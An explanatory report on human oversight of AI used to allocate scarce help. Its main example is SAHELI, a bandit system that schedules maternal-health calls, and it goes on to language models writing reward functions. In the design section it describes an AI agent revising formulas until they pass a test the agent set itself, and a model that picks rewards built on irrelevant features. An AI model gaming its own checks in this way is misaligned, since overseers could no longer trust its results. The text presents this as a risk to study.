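# Human oversight of AI in social-impact decisions: its forms and how well it works

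## What does human oversight mean in AI for social impact?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people deliberately monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. AI for social impact means using AI on problems such as public health, conservation, poverty and public safety, usually to allocate scarce help like a health worker's time, a ranger patrol or an upgrade for a rural clinic. Oversight can begin long before the system makes its first recommendation, while people are choosing the problem and building and testing the model, and it can continue for as long as the system runs.

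The Indian non-profit ARMMAN, which works on maternal and child health, faces a typical allocation problem. In 2013 it started mMitra, a free service that sends recorded health advice to the phones of pregnant women and new mothers. Each message lasts a minute or two and matches the stage of pregnancy or the infant's age. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line and roughly 22% drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can bring a woman back, sometimes just by arranging for the messages to come at a better time. But there are far more women than calls. *SAHELI for Mobile Health Programs in Maternal and Child Care* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports a budget of 1,000 calls a week, in a programme that about 20,000 women were joining every month.

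From April 2022, an AI system called SAHELI (Hindi for "female friend") drew up the weekly list of women to call. It had served more than 350,000 mothers by the time the project behind it ended in the summer of 2025. mMitra continues on a smaller scale as a testing ground for Kilkari, the Indian government's much larger messaging service, which ARMMAN runs with the health ministry. ARMMAN's *Quarterly Impact Report* (2026) lists 38 public health facilities in Mumbai and five hospitals in Pune.

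### How the system chose whom to call

SAHELI used a model called a restless multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a problem in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and can pull only a limited number of levers. In SAHELI, each woman corresponds to a lever and each phone call to a pull. The bandit is "restless" because a woman's listening habits change from week to week whether or not anyone phones her.

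Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe the set-up they first tried with ARMMAN. A woman counts as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Each week, the system either schedules a call to her or does not. The model needs four probabilities for each woman, which are her chances of being engaged next week if she is engaged now and if she is not, each with and without a call. A reward function, the formula that sets how much each outcome is worth to an optimising system, gives one point for every woman engaged in a given week. The system aims to collect as many points as possible over time, with later weeks counting for less, while staying within the weekly number of calls.

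Finding the exact best schedule for thousands of women is impractical, so the system ranks them by an approximation called the Whittle index. A woman's index is the smallest hypothetical bonus for not calling her this week that would make the planner indifferent between calling her and not. A high index means that a call to her is very valuable, and the women with the highest indices make up the list.

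An invented example shows what this ranking favours. Suppose three women have stopped listening. Asha has a 60% chance of resuming next week on her own and a 65% chance after a call. Bina's chances are 10% and 40%, and Chitra's is 5% either way. Over the next week alone, a call adds an expected 0.05 engaged weeks for Asha, 0.30 for Bina and none for Chitra, so Bina gets the call. Chitra is the most likely to be lost to the programme, yet she comes last, because the reward function counts what a call achieves and gives no extra weight to need. People made that choice, and although it can be defended, others may want to question it.

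The probabilities are rough estimates. A newly enrolled woman has no listening history, so the system in use in 2023 used registration details such as age, income and language to match her to one of 20 groups of earlier participants, then gave her that group's probabilities.

Similar problems occur throughout the field. In *AI for Social Impact*, Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) describe their research as making the best use of limited resources for intervention. They define the field as aiming for measurable social benefit and focusing on vulnerable groups that could not commission such research themselves. One of their examples is Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, where 60 rangers at one point patrolled almost 4,000 square kilometres. Child-welfare agencies, courts and benefit offices fit the definition less well, since they often use AI to direct scrutiny as well as help. A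 bad recommendation at ARMMAN means a woman doesn't get a phone call, while one in child welfare can send an investigator to a family's home.

### Systems that decide and systems that build them

SAHELI is a base-level system, the term used in *Towards Foundation-model-based Multiagent System to Accelerate AI for Social Impact* (Zhao, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) for a deployed system that makes or recommends decisions. The paper proposes adding a meta-level system, a set of AI agents that help people build, test or change a base-level system. An AI agent here is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out several steps, often with tools, without instructions for each step.

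In a research proposal, Zhao and colleagues sketch a version of the meta-level system for ARMMAN in which AI agents would set up and monitor the bandit model used to schedule calls, but would never pick which mothers to call. An agent would interview staff and turn their answers into the model's states, actions and reward function. If a programme manager later wanted to prioritise older mothers, an agent would rewrite the reward function to match. Agents would also simulate mothers' behaviour to test a schedule before use, and watch the live system for shifts in listening habits. Until then, researchers and non-profit staff had done most of this work by hand.

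Zhao and colleagues insist on a human in the loop in every part of the meta-level system, with good reason, because errors at the two levels spread differently. A wrong phone number in the base-level system wastes one call, but a badly written reward function can keep a whole group of women off every list, and a health worker reading one week's list would see nothing odd.

### What counts as oversight

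*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a seminar of specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law, gives the fullest recent definition of oversight. It requires one or more people to monitor an AI system's operation and output, and to intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. In their view, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. They also stress that oversight is deliberate: an organisation has to assign the role, train people for it and include it in its procedures. A health worker who notices that her list is full of dead numbers is therefore part of ARMMAN's oversight only if reporting such problems is her job and someone else has the job of acting on the reports.

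Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, which they call real-time, systemic and compliance.

Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. SAHELI had almost none. Software sent the weekly list to an app on the health workers' phones and assigned the names at random among the workers available. The workers then tried to call each woman up to three times. The process had no step for approving or removing names. The workers controlled the conversation, which ARMMAN chose to leave to people under a philosophy it calls "tech plus touch". A woman who was not on the list could still request a call for free by ringing and hanging up.

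Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and then changes the model, the task or the organisation around it. Most of the human work on SAHELI was of this kind. Before deployment, the researchers saw engagement in some groups of women spike or collapse within a week. They traced this to events such as network outages, which health workers helped them understand during field visits, and removed the affected groups from the training data. They also traced poor results to a change in the format of ARMMAN's stored data. ARMMAN's staff pointed out that some registrations had wrong numbers or belonged to women who were not pregnant, so the team stopped considering anyone who had not listened to any messages in six weeks. This rule avoids wasted calls, but it also excludes women with working phones who have lost interest, so someone needs to monitor its effects.

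Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In the framework's example, a hospital compliance officer uses patients' reports to order that a model be retrained. For SAHELI, ethics boards at both ARMMAN and Google approved the experiments and the deployment, the women consented to take part, and the models received only anonymised data. A later study of health behaviour, *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), likewise had the ARMMAN board's approval and the participants' verbal consent. According to ARMMAN's *mMitra* page, the AI models now in development with Google DeepMind for Kilkari will also need the health ministry's approval before they go into use. Such approvals come beforehand, but the compliance layer as Gaube and colleagues define it also needs someone to keep checking after launch.

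### Three levels of success

The least ambitious way for oversight to reduce harm is handover, in which people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. If SAHELI had produced no list one Monday, the staff could have phoned women in order of enrolment, a common practice among non-profits. The calls would have continued, but perhaps to little effect. In a seven-week trial, calling women on the bandit's list cut drops in engagement by about 30%, while calling in order of enrolment made no clear difference.

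Error detection requires more of people, who must spot a faulty output and decide whether to override it. An override is a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. Some of SAHELI's errors were easy to see, such as a phone number that no longer worked, but others were nearly invisible because the list depends on a prediction of what a call would change. A radiologist can recheck a scan, but a health worker who phones a woman never learns what that woman would have done without the call.

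The most demanding level is synergy, where people and AI together do better than either would alone. At ARMMAN, for example, a health worker might know that one woman on the list has gone to stay with her parents, give her slot to someone else and leave the other names unchanged. Field staff often have such knowledge, but Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Generative AI for Social Impact* that it seldom enters training data or objectives. Verma and colleagues call the collaboration in SAHELI highly successful, with the AI supplying the schedule and the health workers providing empathy and counsel. This division of labour is sensible, but it is not synergy in reviewing the AI's list, because the workers had no chance to improve it.

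### In the loop, or watching it

"Human in the loop" is a narrower term than oversight, though people often use the two as synonyms. A human in the loop must act, for example by approving or choosing, before the AI's output takes effect. Under the other common arrangement, sometimes called "human on the loop", the output takes effect unless the person monitoring it steps in. The difference matters most when that person is too busy to review the output, which is then delayed under the first arrangement but takes effect unread under the second.

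Putting a human in the loop does not guarantee oversight. Suppose an ARMMAN supervisor had to approve all 1,000 names each week. At one minute per name, this would take nearly 17 hours, and a minute is hardly enough to learn anything about a woman's circumstances. A supervisor with other duties would probably approve the whole list at once, so there would be a human in the loop but the review would not protect anyone. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

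Their framework separates what a person needs to monitor from what they need to intervene. Monitoring takes access to the right information and the ability to notice warning signs in it and read them correctly. Intervening takes authority, skill, willingness and an action that is feasible in the time available. A supervisor might see that the list is wrong but have no way to stop the app from sending it, or might have a stop button but no information about the women.

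Even a reviewer with both can defer too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other information shows it to be wrong. For example, a supervisor might read a note that a woman's phone number is dead but leave her on the list because the system put her there. Reviewers can also reject good recommendations, so a high override rate doesn't prove careful review. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. To test for this, evaluators need some cases with known answers. One way to create them is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the AI's outputs and see whether reviewers find them.

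### Where people act

People can shape a system at four points: problem formulation, design, field testing and the review of live decisions. Problem formulation comes first and turns a social problem into a technical one by setting the goal, what to predict, the possible actions and the limits. Design comes next, and AI agents are starting to change it. In the process that Kong and colleagues describe, agents translate an expert's instructions into objectives and constraints, and the expert then chooses among a few candidate plans. A field test tries the system with real staff and beneficiaries, before or during wider use.

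| Point | Who acts | What they can change | Example from ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | Managers and field staff of the organisation, AI researchers | The goal, the target to predict, the possible actions, the limits | Using AI to schedule the calls and leaving the conversations to people |
| Design | AI researchers and programme staff, in some projects with AI agents | The data, the reward function, the choice among candidate plans | Leaving out women who have heard no message in six weeks |
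| Field test | Researchers, frontline staff, ethics boards | What the test compares and measures, whether the system goes into use | Comparing the bandit's list with calls in order of enrolment |
| Live decisions | Health workers, caseworkers, judges, their supervisors | A single recommendation, or whether the system keeps running | Health workers conduct the calls but do not edit the list |

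## Who decides what problem the AI is asked to solve?

The researchers behind SAHELI first tried to predict which women might stop engaging. Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, analysed the call records of more than 300,000 women and built a model to identify them. In a pilot, acting on its predictions raised engagement measures by 61%. But, as Mate and colleagues point out, a model like this can flag far more women than the staff can phone, and it offers no way to plan calls from week to week. After several rounds of design with ARMMAN, the researchers changed the question from who was likely to drop out to whom a call would help most. The two questions can have opposite answers, as they do for Chitra in the earlier example.

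Problem formulation involves five choices: whether to build an AI system, whose problem it should solve, what it should predict or maximise, which actions it can recommend, and which limits it must treat as fixed.

Whose problem an AI is asked to solve can determine who gets help. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how US universities use data to allocate financial aid. A university could spend $20,000 on full tuition for one needy student. If it instead splits the money among four wealthier applicants who would otherwise enrol elsewhere, it gains $240,000 over four years from the rest of their fees. A model that predicts how each applicant will respond to a discount solves the university's revenue problem at the expense of equally qualified but poorer applicants.

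An aid officer who reviewed these offers one at a time could correct a wrong income figure. But every offer might be right by the model's standard, and poorer applicants would still lose out. Testing the model's accuracy may not reveal the problem either. Passi and Barocas give the example of arrests, which police and courts often use as a stand-in for crime, although they are a racially biased record of it. If the training and test data share the same biased labels, the model can score well by reproducing the bias, and the test will not show when it is wrong.

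Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *The Situate AI Guidebook*, draw a similar lesson from earlier research on public agencies. Later fixes are unlikely to achieve much if the problem formulation is wrong, and teams that have invested in one idea become reluctant to consider others.

### ARMMAN's problem as a Markov decision process

The formulation that ARMMAN and the researchers settled on treats each woman as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions. At each step the planner sees the current state, picks an action and collects a reward, and chance then determines the next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these chances depend only on the current state and action, and on nothing that happened before. One step is a week, and Verma and colleagues write the elements of the bandit model described earlier as:

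- **States:** *s* = 1 (engaged) or *s* = 0 (not engaged).
- **Actions:** *a* = 1 (call) or *a* = 0 (no call).
- **Transition probabilities:** *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the chance of moving from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a*.
- **Reward:** *R*(*s*) = *s*.
- **Budget:** the values of *a* for all the women in a week add up to no more than *K*, the weekly limit on calls.

The planner tries to maximise the expected value of *R*₀ + β*R*₁ + β²*R*₂ + …, summed over all the women. The discount factor β is below 1, so later weeks count for less.

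Bina's case shows why the planner looks ahead. She has stopped listening, and her chance of resuming next week is 10% on her own and 40% after a call. Suppose that once she is engaged, she has an 80% chance of staying engaged for another week without a call. If a health worker calls her now but nobody calls next week, her chance of being engaged is 40% in the first week and 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 38% in the second. With no call at all, the chances are 10% and 17%. Ignoring the discount, the call adds 0.51 engaged weeks over the two weeks, compared with 0.30 in the first week alone.

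An AI agent could propose something for every element of this model, but each depends on facts or judgements that have to come from staff or mothers.

| Element | What an AI agent could propose | What staff or mothers would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| States | Finer states, such as the number of weeks since a woman last listened | Why women stop, for example a shared phone or the loss of a pregnancy |
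| Actions | Options from similar programmes, such as changing the hour of the messages | What the workers are able to do and what the women would welcome |
| Transition probabilities | Estimates from past records, with a warning where the data are thin | Whether a sudden drop reflects the women's habits or a network failure |
| Reward | Several formulas, each with the list of calls it would produce | What the programme is for and who should come first |
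| Budget | A value of *K* based on staff rosters | Whether *K* could rise, and unwritten rules about calls |

Some of these gaps had visible effects. ARMMAN had a rule that a woman should receive only one call in a set number of weeks, and the basic model could not represent it. Mate and colleagues added "sleeping states", which take a woman out of consideration for a while after a call. An agent with access to the call records might have noticed the intervals between calls, but it would have had to ask someone whether they reflected a rule.

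The list of actions is just as restrictive. If many women stop listening because the messages arrive while they are at work, sending the messages at a different time might cost less than phoning everyone. A model whose only actions are "call" and "don't call" cannot recommend changing the time.

The reward and the probabilities together determine which women the system favours. In the first week of the 2021 trial, the bandit selected only women who were not engaged, and they came from just four of the researchers' 40 groups of participants. Calling in order of enrolment reached 20 groups. The bandit did better by its own measure, as 31% of the disengaged women it selected that week were engaged by week seven, against 14% under the enrolment order. But ARMMAN cannot settle whether it is acceptable for most groups to get no calls in a given week by improving its estimates of the probabilities.

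### When the target stands in for the goal

ARMMAN wants to improve the health of mothers and babies, but its model measures whether women listen to its messages. Listening is a proxy for health, which is harder to observe, and a woman can play a message for 30 seconds without ever taking an iron tablet.

Verma and colleagues describe a later study that looked at health behaviour directly. It compared women whom the system had selected and health workers had phoned with similar women whom the system had selected in a control group, where nobody was phoned. Interviewers completed 1,554 interviews about three months after the women's due dates. The phoned women scored higher on average for still taking calcium (0.306 against 0.244) and for knowing that the baby had a healthy birth weight (0.836 against 0.766). Both differences were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The difference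 for iron tablets (0.283 against 0.234) was not (p = 0.098), although Verma and colleagues list it among their significant results.

This is encouraging, but it is more direct evidence that the calls help than that listening is a good target. A conversation with a health worker may have persuaded some women to take calcium whether or not they listened to more messages afterwards. The answers were also self-reported, and scores for both supplements stayed low in both groups.

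Predictive accuracy can be a poor proxy too. The first version of the bandit learned to predict each woman's transition probabilities as accurately as possible, then used them to plan calls. A later version used "decision-focused learning", which trains the model on how much listening its call schedule would produce. In a trial with 3,000 women in each group, the accuracy-trained version reduced drops in engagement by 10% compared with no calls from health workers, and the decision-focused version reduced them by 31%. This large gain came from changing only what the model was trained to do. The choice of listening as the goal also matters more now, because the system is better at increasing it.

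Passi and Barocas documented a project in which the proxy failed. One of them worked as a data scientist at a US e-commerce company for six months in 2017, and they drew on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes. The company's subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Its project manager wanted data science to improve the "quality" of these leads, and the teams had to decide what "quality" meant.

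The teams first agreed that a good lead was someone a particular dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their financing decisions with CarCorp, so there was too little data to predict them. The teams then turned to credit scores, which mattered to dealers, although CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. The business analysts supplied a rule of thumb that a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chances of getting financing. The goal of improving lead quality had become predicting whose credit score was above 500.

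The model could not do the task because many people scored between 476 and 525, on either side of the threshold, and its accuracy for them was at best slightly better than chance. Free outside data did not help. The team did not know whether paid data would, and decided not to buy it. The company halted the project two months later.

If the model had worked, people with scores below 500 might never have reached a dealer, even though dealers had financed some such people before. The original plan of matching people to dealers would have given more of them a chance, but it would also have copied any bias in the dealers' past decisions. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is obviously fairer, but they find it striking that nobody on the project explicitly debated the question. The choice followed from missing data, the price of new data and a piece of market wisdom. CarCorp was a commercial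 business, but a non-profit with less data and less money is at least as likely to end up predicting whatever its records contain.

### Deciding not to build

Kawakami and colleagues designed a toolkit to help organisations decide whether to build an AI system, whereas most toolkits for responsible AI assume that decision has already been made. Over eight months they worked with 32 people from four US public agencies and three community advocacy groups: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and 11 community advocates.

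One participant said that agency leaders had asked the participant's team for an algorithm to help decide whom to investigate for fraud. The team tried to talk the leaders out of it, because the model would wrongly flag many people and an investigation is highly intrusive. Agencies need an agreed process for deciding what problems AI is asked to solve. Without one, whether such an objection succeeds depends on who raises it and who is listening. Going ahead can do serious harm. Kawakami and colleagues cite MiDAS, a fraud-detection system that Michigan's unemployment agency used for more than two years before realising that it had falsely flagged over 90% of its cases. The system affected hundreds of thousands of people.

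The guidebook contains 132 questions: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on society and law, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on how the organisation would run the system. For one question, participants imagine that the tool improves its target outcome perfectly, then say what new problems this might create elsewhere. For ARMMAN, they would imagine that every woman listened every week and ask whether the clinics had enough calcium tablets.

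A facilitator chooses the topics and invites the participants, who discuss some of the questions. The facilitator then writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it and the main counter-arguments. The agency publishes the report for comment. An early version required everyone to agree before a project could proceed, but participants thought this impractical and unnecessary. Two frontline workers suggested that they and their colleagues meet separately first, since some would hesitate to speak in front of managers.

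These procedures are sensible, but there is little evidence yet that they change decisions. The agencies planned to pilot the guidebook after the study. Four of the 19 agencies the researchers contacted took part, so the people who helped design the guidebook were probably more open to such discussions than most.

A field trial can also test whether an organisation needs AI. The 2021 ARMMAN trial included a group called in order of enrolment partly for this reason. Mate and colleagues reasoned that if a simple list worked, ARMMAN might not need the bandit. The list did not work, and that result is a stronger argument for building SAHELI than any forecast of its accuracy.

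### What affected communities can decide

In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue that the people an AI system will affect should decide whether and how to use it. They object to judging a project by its total benefit, because a large enough gain for the majority can hide a loss for a minority. They propose instead the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, under which a project is judged by whether it expands what the worst-off people are able to do and be. ARMMAN's reward function is the kind of total they criticise, since it gives the same credit regardless of who the woman is.

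Bondi and colleagues propose paying community members for their time and giving community representatives the power to end the project. They are wary of simple votes because a majority might favour a polluting factory whose harm would fall on the people living beside it. They prefer moderated discussion aimed at decisions everyone can reasonably accept, with particular weight given to the concerns of marginalised groups. They admit that it is hard to know what to do when people still disagree.

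Two workshops on tuberculosis in Mumbai identified needs that AI researchers alone would not have considered, according to a paper written partly by people who helped run them. The paper lists the participants as health officials, non-profits, researchers, and experts from medicine and industry, so the workshops are good evidence for talking to practitioners but weaker evidence for involving patients.

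At ARMMAN, staff had far more influence than mothers on how the problem was formulated. The women consented to the messages and calls, but Mate and colleagues did not interview them or collect their feedback during the 2021 trial. Consulting every participant on every change would be impractical, but a small paid panel of mothers could say whether women like Chitra should get some calls even when a call rarely works. Bondi and colleagues also point to a food-rescue programme for which researchers collected people's views on which food pantries should receive donations. The researchers used these views to create simulated voters, so nobody had to consult participants about each delivery.

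Official and independent guidance increasingly recommends consulting the public. The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *AI Public Participation and Engagement* gives city agencies preliminary advice on how to do it. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), from the US research institute Data & Society, recommends asking for public input while a project is still an idea. It is written for organisations without large technical teams, which can learn much about likely harms just by talking to the people affected. The timing matters because, as one advocate told Kawakami and colleagues, community feedback often arrives when the tool already exists.

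### Could an AI agent draft the formulation?

All this takes time that many non-profits don't have. Zhao and colleagues note that formulating a problem usually takes many rounds of discussion and a field trip, and that some of the work is repetitive. They propose AI agents that would interview staff, identify the people or organisations to model, and choose a formal description such as a Markov decision process (MDP). An agent could also talk to beneficiaries in their own language and without time limits. This may be the most valuable part of the idea, since no research team could hold long conversations with thousands of mothers. But Zhao and colleagues present the agents as a vision and report no trial of them.

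Researchers have tested the narrower skill of turning a written problem into mathematics. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) tests GPT-5, LLaMA and DeepSeek on four optimisation problems with six ways of prompting. It scores the decision variables, constraints and objective separately, as well as the quality of the solution. This is more informative than a single mark, because a model can get the objective right and omit a constraint. *NLData2Opt* (2026) is a benchmark for working out the parameters of an optimisation model from plain language and data. The conclusions of *Peering Inside the Black Box* mention no check by domain experts. Such a check would matter more than a higher score, because a model told to maximise listening can write a correct formula for it even if listening is the wrong goal.

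ARMMAN's history shows the risk. If an agent had interviewed the team when it wanted to predict drop-outs, the agent might have formulated that problem very well, and the discussions that led to a better problem might never have happened.

Researchers also have strong reasons to see the work at first hand. Perrault and colleagues begin their projects with what they call immersion, often travelling to the site to learn who makes the decisions, what they know and what they can do. Immersion can still miss important problems. Officers could not follow the patrol schedules the team designed to catch fare evaders on Los Angeles trains, because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting their patrols. The researchers rebuilt the model as a Markov decision process that allowed for interruptions, and in a 21-day test in 2013, officers using the new schedules caught significantly more evaders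 than the usual patrols did. The team had planned patrols for other agencies, yet learned of this problem only when officers tried the schedules. To discover it beforehand, an interviewer, human or AI, would have had to think to ask what happens when a patrol runs late.

Zhao and colleagues hope that a language model's general knowledge will help to uncover undocumented information. The model may suggest good questions, but it is unlikely to contain the answers because, as Kong and colleagues observe, the tacit knowledge of frontline staff rarely reaches training data. Simulated people cannot supply the answers either. *KITA AI* (2026), which describes AI personas that debate policy questions from different viewpoints, warns against treating their output as a consultation with the population.

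How an agent asks its questions also matters. If it opens by asking whether the programme should maximise engagement, most people will say yes. To avoid biasing participants, Kawakami and colleagues had them write their own questions on a blank board before showing them what others had written. An agent could similarly ask a health worker to describe a bad week before it mentions engagement, rewards or calls.

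Checking the result is the hardest part. Zhao and colleagues require a human in the loop, but one of their reasons for using agents is that non-profits lack AI-trained staff. A programme manager cannot meaningfully approve a reward function they cannot read. An agent could help by applying each draft to last month's records and showing who would and would not have received a call, and which groups would have received none. The manager could then notice, without any mathematics, that women like Chitra never appear on the list.

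## What do people decide when AI agents help design the system?

Kong and colleagues propose a workflow in which a programme manager only has to say who should come first and then choose a plan at the end, so even a manager who cannot write a reward function can take part. How much the manager actually decides depends largely on the steps between those two choices.

### From a sentence to a plan

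In this workflow, an expert first gives guidance in text or speech, such as to put 20% more air marshals on the London route next week because of the Olympics. An agent turns the guidance into a formal limit or a change to the reward function. An ordinary optimisation solver then computes a plan, and the agent runs simulations and revises its formulas until the result meets the requirements. Finally, the expert chooses among a few candidate plans based on different readings of the guidance or different settings.

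| Step | What the expert sees | What can go wrong unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the priority | Their own words | The agent settles an ambiguity without asking, such as which routes lose the marshals that London gains |
| Turning it into mathematics | A line of code, if the agent shows it | The formula does not do what the words asked |
| Planning | Nothing, unless the agent reports its simulations | The agent revises a formula until it passes a test that the agent itself has set |
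| Choosing a plan | A few plans with a summary of each | All the candidates share an error, or a better plan is missing |

An example limit in Kong and colleagues' paper sets weekly visits to a village at zero. Suppose an agent wrote this limit because a flood had closed the road, but gave it no end date. The village would still get no visits after the road reopened. Every candidate plan would obey the limit, so an expert comparing the plans would see no sign of the mistake.

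### A priority that changes nothing

A formula can also fail to have any effect. To illustrate the second step, Kong and colleagues print this reward:

`engaged + 3 * (lowest_education or second_lowest_education)`

The part in brackets is 1 for a woman in either of the two lowest education groups and 0 for everyone else. In ARMMAN's model, this reward would produce exactly the same call list as before, even though it appears to strongly favor less-educated women.

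The planner chooses whom to call based on how much difference a call makes. Under this formula, a less-educated woman brings in 3 extra points every week, whether or not she listens and whether or not anyone phones her, so the 3 points cancel when the planner compares calling her with not calling her.

Devi and Esha are two invented mothers who have both stopped listening, and only one call is available. Devi is in the lowest education group, and her chance of listening next week is 20% without a call and 35% with one. Esha finished school, and her chance is 20% without a call and 50% with one. The table gives the expected reward for the coming week.

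| Reward function | Devi, called | Devi, not called | Gain from calling Devi | Gain from calling Esha | Who gets the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engaged | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Esha |
| engaged + 3 × low education | 3.35 | 3.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Esha |
| engaged × (1 + 3 × low education) | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Devi |

Looking further ahead does not make the added points change Devi's place in the ranking. With a discount factor β, they are worth 3 + 3β + 3β² + … = 3/(1 − β) with or without a call. If the bonus is multiplied instead, it depends on whether Devi listens, which a call can change.

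A manager could easily miss the mistake because the formula contains the right group and a large number. The total reward rises by 3 points a week for every less-educated woman in the programme, so a report of "reward earned by less-educated women" would show a large improvement. Comparing the old and new call lists would reveal the problem in seconds.

The multiplied form gives no priority to someone like Chitra, from the earlier example, because a call brings her no gain to multiply. If the manager wants less-educated women to get more calls even where calls rarely work, the system needs a rule about calls. Zhao and colleagues suggest one such rule, that every beneficiary must receive enough help within a set time. "Prioritise less-educated women" could mean either policy, so an agent should ask which one the manager means.

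### Letting a language model write the reward

*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the multiplied form. The instructions to its language model include a worked example in which the bonus applies only to women who are listening. The example matters because the written rule, that rewards must increase with engagement, also allows the added form.

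Their system takes one sentence from a person, such as a request to focus slightly on the oldest women. A language model, Google's Gemini Pro, receives the sentence with a list of 43 recorded features, including age, income, language and phone ownership, and writes two candidate rewards as code. The system trains a calling policy on each, simulates the results and calculates each group's share of all engaged weeks. The language model uses these shares to pick the better candidate, which becomes the starting point for a second round. The method requires no other human input, so the model also makes the final choice that Kong and colleagues would leave to the expert.

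Behari and colleagues tested 16 instructions in simulations based on the records of 7,668 mothers. They scored each policy on a scale where 0 means calling women at random and 1 means following a reward the researchers had written for that instruction. ARMMAN's usual reward, which treats all women alike, averaged 0.57. The language model's rewards averaged 0.87 without the review of simulated results and 0.93 with it. The review didn't help with the instruction about low education, where the score was 0.78 without it and 0.74 with it.

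These are good results, but the scale measures agreement with the researchers' formula, which is only one reading of the instruction. The instruction about age asked for a slight focus on the oldest women while still prioritising everyone. The researchers' formula gives 2.1 points for an engaged woman in the oldest group and 0.1 for any other engaged woman, a ratio of 21 to 1. In one of the language model's formulas the ratio was 1.2 to 1, which is arguably closer to "slight". The researchers also took "low education" to mean only women recorded as illiterate, which leaves out those who stopped at primary school. A health worker might have disagreed with either choice.

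The vaguest instruction asked for a slight preference for women who might have technical trouble reaching a phone. The researchers took this to mean women whose husband or family owned the phone. In one run that Behari and colleagues print in full, the language model's first candidate favoured these women if they were aged 31 to 50. The model chose its second candidate, which gave the largest bonuses to women aged 30 or under, a smaller one to Gujarati speakers and the smallest to women whose family owned the phone.

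The two candidates produced nearly the same simulated results. Women without their own phone accounted for 65% of the engaged weeks under the first and 66% under the second. Gujarati speakers accounted for none under either, so the simulation could not show what their bonus would do. A manager who saw only these results would have had no reason to object, but anyone who read the formula would have asked what speaking Gujarati had to do with reaching a phone. Reviewers need the results to spot the useless added bonus and the formula to spot the Gujarati one.

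Across all runs of this instruction, only about 6% of the features in the model's formulas matched the researchers' choice, yet the policies scored 0.92. Behari and colleagues suggest the model may have found other features that correlate with phone ownership. These substitutes could stop working when the programme moves to a new region, which is one of the times ARMMAN would want to change its priorities.

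Gemini Pro dates from December 2023, and a current model would probably write better formulas. But "slightly" would still be ambiguous unless someone defined it. Behari and colleagues say that health experts should monitor the group results in any real deployment and intervene where an instruction is unclear.

### When two priorities compete

Many instructions name more than one group. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) tested the Decision-Language Model on pairs of priorities, such as older women and women with low incomes. The model's choices were hard to predict. It sometimes strongly favoured one group, and sometimes chose a reward that harmed one group when another candidate would have been better for both.

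Their alternative separates writing the rewards from choosing one. A language model writes 20 candidates. A separate component, the adjudicator, scores each candidate on each priority and combines the scores using a rule the user selects. Suppose candidate A scores 20 for low-income women and 1 for older women, while candidate B scores 8 and 7. The utilitarian rule adds the scores and picks A, by 21 to 15. The Nash rule multiplies them and picks B, by 56 to 20. The egalitarian rule compares only the lower scores and also picks B, by 7 to 1. A manager can understand the choice of rule without reading code, and that choice settles how to balance the priorities, which the Decision-Language Model had done differently from one case to the next.

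The adjudicator can also protect groups that the instruction doesn't mention. In one simulation, a request to prioritise low-income women reduced engagement among highly educated women, which a manager might not expect or want. In simulations with 2,100 women and 210 calls a week, Verma and colleagues tried two ways of preventing such shifts. They took the women's listening habits without calls from ARMMAN's records, but generated the effects of calls artificially because the records contained too few calls.

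| Method | Total gain for the prioritised groups | Unintended shift among other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| The same, with a written request to leave other groups unchanged | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Adjudicator | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Adjudicator, with the shift as a scored objective | 15.4% | 0.099 |

Asking the language model to avoid side effects barely reduced them and wiped out the gain for the groups meant to benefit. Measuring the side effects and factoring them into the choice cut them by more than two-thirds. So people keep more control when their wishes become scores that a separate component checks than when they only add a sentence to the instructions, though they still have to think of the side effect first.

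Verma and colleagues prove a limit on the harm from errors in the estimated scores. If every score is between 90% and 111% of the true one, the chosen reward is at most 19% worse, by the user's own rule, than the best candidate. The proof compares only the 20 candidates that the language model wrote, so if all of them are poor, the chosen reward will be too.

### Expert advice on Ethiopia's health posts

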